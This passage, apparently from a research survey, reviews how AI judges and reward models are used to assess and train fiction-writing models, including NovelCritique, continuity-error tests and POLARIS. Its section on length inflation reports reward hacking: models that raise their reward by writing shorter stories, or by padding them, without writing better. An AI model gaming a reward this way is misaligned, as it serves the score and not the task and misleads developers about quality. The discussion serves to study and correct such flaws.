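A summary is cheaper because the judge can reuse it, and it lets an author get an assessment from a plan and some sample pages before finishing the book. Replacing GPT-4o's summaries with ones from the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini made no significant difference, while more detailed summaries helped slightly. But a summary can omit the sentence that causes a structural fault or introduce new faults. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025), the best detector reported plot holes over 50% more often in machine summaries than in the original stories. A judge that reads only the summary could therefore mistake the summarizer's error for a flaw in the book.

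### A critic trained on readers' reviews

Yang and Jin's own judge, NovelCritique, is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 176,000 reviews of 450 books. It reads a book's title, genres, premise, summary and excerpts, then writes a critique of each aspect, an overall assessment and a rating.

People with moderate opinions are less likely to write reviews, so the researchers removed reviews from this data until the remaining ratings matched the distribution of all ratings for the book, including those without a review. They also adjusted for harsh and generous reviewers, much as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for LAMP's writers.

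NovelCritique reached a tau of 0.277, which corresponds to ranking about 64% of pairs correctly. This clearly improves on GPT-4o, but the signal is still weak. With about 390 reviews per training book, the model had plenty of evidence about how readers reacted to each book, but it had only 450 books from which to learn what caused those reactions. Some of its accuracy may come from the genre and premise. The main results don't include a model that saw only the genre and premise, so they don't show how much the story itself contributed.

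The untrained judges tended to focus on a book's strengths and say little about its weaknesses, so they gave good scores to books that readers disliked. For example, GPT-4o praised the "well-paced storytelling" of *Remedial Magic*, a fantasy novel with an average rating of 2.9, whereas NovelCritique called the pacing slow and the jumps between characters' perspectives confusing. Both still gave the plot 3.5. Asking the untrained judges to list advantages and disadvantages made them too critical.

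A reviewer's criticism is more useful for revision than the rating. A reviewer who complains of confusing jumps between perspectives identifies a structural fault, but seldom says which chapters to change. Reviewers also read the finished book, so the data contains no revised version that would show whether acting on the complaint helps.

### Contradictions between distant passages

A judge can find some structural faults by checking whether a story contradicts itself. Ahuja and colleagues call such a contradiction a continuity error. If F is the set of statements that a story f presents as true, then a statement φ in F is an error when

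$$\text{True}(f,\,F\setminus\{\phi\})\;\Rightarrow\;\text{True}(f,\,\neg\phi).$$

In words, everything else in the story implies that φ is false. The full definition also allows for common knowledge that a story needn't state, such as the fact that people can't breathe underwater.

The researchers planted these errors in stories by people, using language models for most of the work:

1. **Divide:** split the story into three acts.
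2. **Choose:** pick a fact from the first act that matters moderately to the rest.
3. **Rewrite:** write a version of the whole story in which that fact is false.
4. **Join:** attach the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. **Check:** filter the results with a model, then have at least three people confirm each error.

Suppose the original first act establishes that Anna never learned to swim. In the rewritten later acts, she might swim out to the burning boathouse, which makes sense in the rewritten version but contradicts the original opening.

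The main test has 414 stories averaging 731 words, half of them with a planted error. A second test has 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words. Almost every model did little better than guessing on the longer stories, and more reasoning didn't help. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and were from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since used the same stories in work on models that reason about fiction.

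In the harder version of the task, a model must identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that it contradicts. A span edit can't record both locations together, but planting errors provides them with little effort. Of the stories that people checked, about 70% passed. A developer could train a critic on such examples, although Ahuja and colleagues used them only for testing.

Many structural faults don't involve a contradiction, though. Anna's early disclosure is consistent with everything that follows, so even a perfect detector of continuity errors wouldn't flag it. It also wouldn't flag a slow middle or a subplot that adds nothing.

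### Reviews on fourteen separate criteria

*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* covers a wider range of faults, using stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. Its criteria come from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions that the researchers turned into scores from 1 to 10. The criteria include pacing, the balance of scene and exposition, the ending, and character depth.

Language models generated the whole dataset of 263,911 stories with reviews. One model wrote the long stories from Reddit prompts, and three others reviewed them in the role of fiction editors, one criterion at a time. The researchers dropped one reviewer that gave a score of 10 in 93% of cases. Another model then merged the two remaining reviews of each story into a report. When a further model checked 700 of these reports, only 73% passed as free of false claims about the story, compared with 91%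 and 83% of the reviews from the two reviewers.

The researchers trained three small judges, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on these reports. They measured agreement with the teachers' scores using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and penalizes large differences more. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model differed greatly between criteria:

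| Criterion | Agreement with the teachers |
|---|---|
| World-building and sensory detail | 0.73 |
| Quality of the ending | 0.71 |
| Pacing | 0.36 |
| Balance of scene and exposition | 0.29 |
| Structural flexibility | 0.15 |

Three structural criteria have the lowest kappa values here, but this doesn't prove that structure is harder to learn. Kappa is also low when the teachers' scores are noisy or hardly vary, and the two teachers agreed only weakly with each other. No person scored any of the stories, so we don't know whether the student or the teachers were closer to an editor's view.

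In a second version of the training data, the two original reviews came before the merged report, so that the judge would learn to reason first. This reduced the share of complete reports from nearly 100% to between 86% and 91%. In most failures, the judge repeated similar comments, often hundreds of times, and never reached the report.

About 96% of these loops occurred on three criteria, most often pacing. The pacing prompt asks the reviewer to list the scenes that compress or stretch time and assess each one, which gives a model many chances to repeat itself. The training examples contained almost no repetition on this scale, so the judges hadn't simply copied it. Sampling more randomly reduced the loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5% in a test on 200 stories, but agreement with the teachers fell slightly.

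The Qwen3 judge's scores were closer to the teachers' when it used reasoning to complete its report than when the same judge skipped it, by 0.042 on the kappa scale. But its average agreement was still lower than that of the judge trained without reasoning (0.49 against 0.52). The reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* did benefit from reasoning, perhaps because its training also rewarded correct choices, though the two tasks differ greatly in length and format.

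### A writer trained by a structured judge

Other researchers have used detailed criteria to train a writing model. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on requests for stories of 1,000 to 4,000 words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged every story during training. It scored six strengths, including narrative arc, pacing and character, for up to 100 points in total. It then deducted points for ten kinds of fault, including contradictions, over-explanation, structural drift and predictability. The raw score is

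$$s = P - N + B - D,$$

where P is the total for strengths, N the total for faults, and B and D are a small bonus and penalty for anything the list doesn't cover. The judge had to quote evidence from the story. The criteria draw on narrative theory and on the kind of feedback that writers get in workshops and from editors, but no editor judged a story during training.

The researchers also wanted to stop training from stalling when all of the model's stories for a prompt score about the same. They therefore added a published human story to each group of five machine stories. The model's own stories alone determine the group's average μ and standard deviation σ, and the human story gets the advantage

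$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^*-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where r* is its reward and α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the machine stories score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and the human story scores 0.6, the best machine story has an advantage of about 1.6 and the human story about 1.9. The update therefore pushes the model towards the human story somewhat harder than towards its own best attempt.

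### How length inflates a reward

A judge that deducts points for faults can favour short stories. If a model over-explains once every 500 words, a 1,000-word story contains two such passages and a 4,000-word story contains eight. The model can raise its reward by writing less, without improving a sentence. Rajendhran and colleagues observed this problem and multiplied the reward by

$$\ell(n)=\max\!\left(0.15,\;\sqrt{n/n_{\text{target}}}\right),$$

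where n is the story's length and n_target the requested length. A story at half the requested length keeps 71% of its reward, and one at a quarter keeps 50%. The researchers chose this mild correction because stronger length penalties often made training unstable.

The factor also multiplies negative rewards, so a bad story that would get −0.4 at full length gets only −0.2 at a quarter of the length. It exceeds 1 when a story is too long. A separate penalty for missing the target length has to offset both effects.

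A reward can also favour longer text. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, a model whose reward was based on readers' votes raised that reward by padding its stories. A list of faults tends to favour shorter text, while a general preference score may favour longer text, so developers need to check which one a particular reward favours.

The researchers tested the trained model, POLARIS-9B, on 180 new prompts for stories of up to 12,000 words, three times the maximum length in training. GPT-5.4 scored the stories using the same criteria. A score is negative when the points for faults exceed those for strengths.

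| Stories by | Score, all lengths | Score, 8,000–12,000 words | Share of requested length written, 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 59.5 | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.4 | 47.1 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 18.5 | −11.8 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 | – |
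| POLARIS-9B | 52.1 | 44.1 | 72% |

Gemma scored higher than POLARIS-9B on the longest stories, but it wrote only about a third of the requested length. GPT-5.4 scored its own stories higher than the human ones overall, but at 8,000 to 12,000 words it scored the human stories 12 points above its own. The human lead in this test therefore appears only in longer work, where structure presumably matters more, and that range has only 30 prompts.

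Training the model to imitate the same human stories made it far worse. Scheurer and colleagues had likewise found that better texts don't always make better training targets. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with the judge. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 for the longest stories, but each version had only one training run, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

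Two human annotators rated a much smaller sample of 60 texts in all. Counting ties as half a win, POLARIS-9B beat the untrained model in 67.5% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 12 points, and did about as well as a Qwen model three times its size. The prompts came from general writing benchmarks, and not all were for stories; one was for the background to a research project on supermarket software. The annotators liked the model's distinctive voice but complained of overloaded language, contradictory details and confusing transitions. The test gives little evidence about how well the model structures a 10,000-word story.

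### Rewarding a plan

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to plan long pieces before writing them and to write short pieces, such as greetings, directly. Their reward model first writes criteria for each request, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, then compares two of the writing model's answers without seeing their plans.

The winner gets 2 points and the loser −2. An answer to a long request loses 5 points if it has no plan, and up to 5 more if it is too short. Without length penalties, a planned story that loses scores −2, while an unplanned one that wins scores −3. This strongly encourages the model to plan, but the planning penalty depends only on whether a plan exists. A useless plan, or one that the story doesn't follow, doesn't lower the score unless the story becomes worse.

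Wei and colleagues describe the resulting ability to choose when to plan as emergent. Accuracy at this choice rose from 74.5% to 91.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it fell for the smallest model. Training penalized every wrong choice, so "learned" seems to describe the gain better than "emergent".

The "long" responses were also fairly short, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words including the plan. The story preferences used for the reward model came from LitBench, whose test stories average about 550 words.

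The evidence for expert agreement is also unclear. The abstract claims close agreement with expert evaluations, but the paper elsewhere describes its 80.7% figure for LitBench as agreement with commercial language models. The corresponding result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73.1%, closely matches the accuracy that Fein and colleagues measured against Reddit votes, so the 80.7% may instead measure agreement with those votes, which are not expert judgments either. After training, the 8-billion-parameter writer's average score on WritingBench rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, but a model assigned those scores too.

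Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, rewarded the content of a plan without using a judge. They used 30 novels from 2024 or later, averaging 139,000 tokens. A planning model reads a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter to be written, then writes a detailed plan for that chapter. A frozen copy of the original model writes the chapter, and the reward is based on how much the plan helps that copy predict the author's real chapter.

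The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. With x for the story information, a for the plan and y for the real chapter, the percentage improvement is

$$I = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x,a)}{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

A plan earns no reward if it improves perplexity by less than 0.05% and the full reward of 1 if it improves it by 2% or more, with two intermediate levels between those thresholds. The improvement compounds across tokens, so 2% makes the exact text of a 3,000-token chapter more than 10²⁶ times as likely.

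This reward captures longer-range choices than a paragraph edit does. Suppose the planner is given a sketch in which Anna confesses late in the book, and the author's real chapter 3 doesn't reveal what caused the fire. A plan that also withholds the cause should make the chapter's wording more predictable, and so receive a higher reward than a plan that reveals it. Over many chapters, a planner might learn when authors withhold information.

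But the planner's synopsis already includes what happens in the chapter, so the author has made most of the structural decisions. The reward also treats the published chapter as the only right answer, so a plan for a better chapter would score badly if it made the published one harder to predict. The planner never receives a flawed draft or an explanation of its flaws.

People preferred chapters written with the trained planner's help to chapters from untrained and fine-tuned models on almost every measure, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy. This is good evidence that the plans improved individual chapters when the system worked from a human author's synopsis, but nobody used it to write a whole novel.

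### No writer trained on editors' critiques of manuscripts

No one appears to have published a study of a writing model trained on human structural critiques of full manuscripts, with editors judging the results. The table shows which parts of such an experiment exist.

| Study | Length of the texts | Source of the judgments | What the signal trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Jin | Novels of about 90,000 words, read as summaries | Goodreads readers | A judge |
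| Ahuja and colleagues | Stories of up to 4,000 words | Planted errors that people checked | Nothing, since it was a test |
| *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* | Stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words | Language models | A judge |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Up to 4,000 words in training and 12,000 in tests | A language model | A writer |
| Wei and colleagues | Up to about 3,000 words | A reward model trained on preferences | A writer |
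| Gurung and Lapata | Chapters of up to 5,000 words, with summaries of the book | The author's real next chapter | A planner for a writer |

Only Yang and Jin had human critiques of whole books, and those came from readers rather than editors. Among the studies of shorter texts, *Rewarding Creativity* had screenwriters help train a writer, but they gave no reasons for their choices. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* used human judgments of critiques, but to train critics rather than writers. Ye and Benton's method has the right design, but they tested it on 1,000-word stories with an AI model as the expert.

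Computing costs alone don't explain why nobody has tried this with novels. POLARIS-9B generated about 6,400 stories during training, which cost just under $500 including the judge. A 90,000-word novel is about 38 times as long as the average story in its training data, so the same number of novels would cost roughly $19,000 if costs rose in proportion to length. The real figure would be higher because processing long texts is less efficient, but a large developer could still afford it.

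A reliable judge would be harder to obtain. NovelCritique correctly ranks only about 64% of pairs of published novels, and the novels in those pairs have different plots and genres. A writing model would need a judge that can compare several attempts at the same novel, which might differ only by a six-word sentence in chapter 3.
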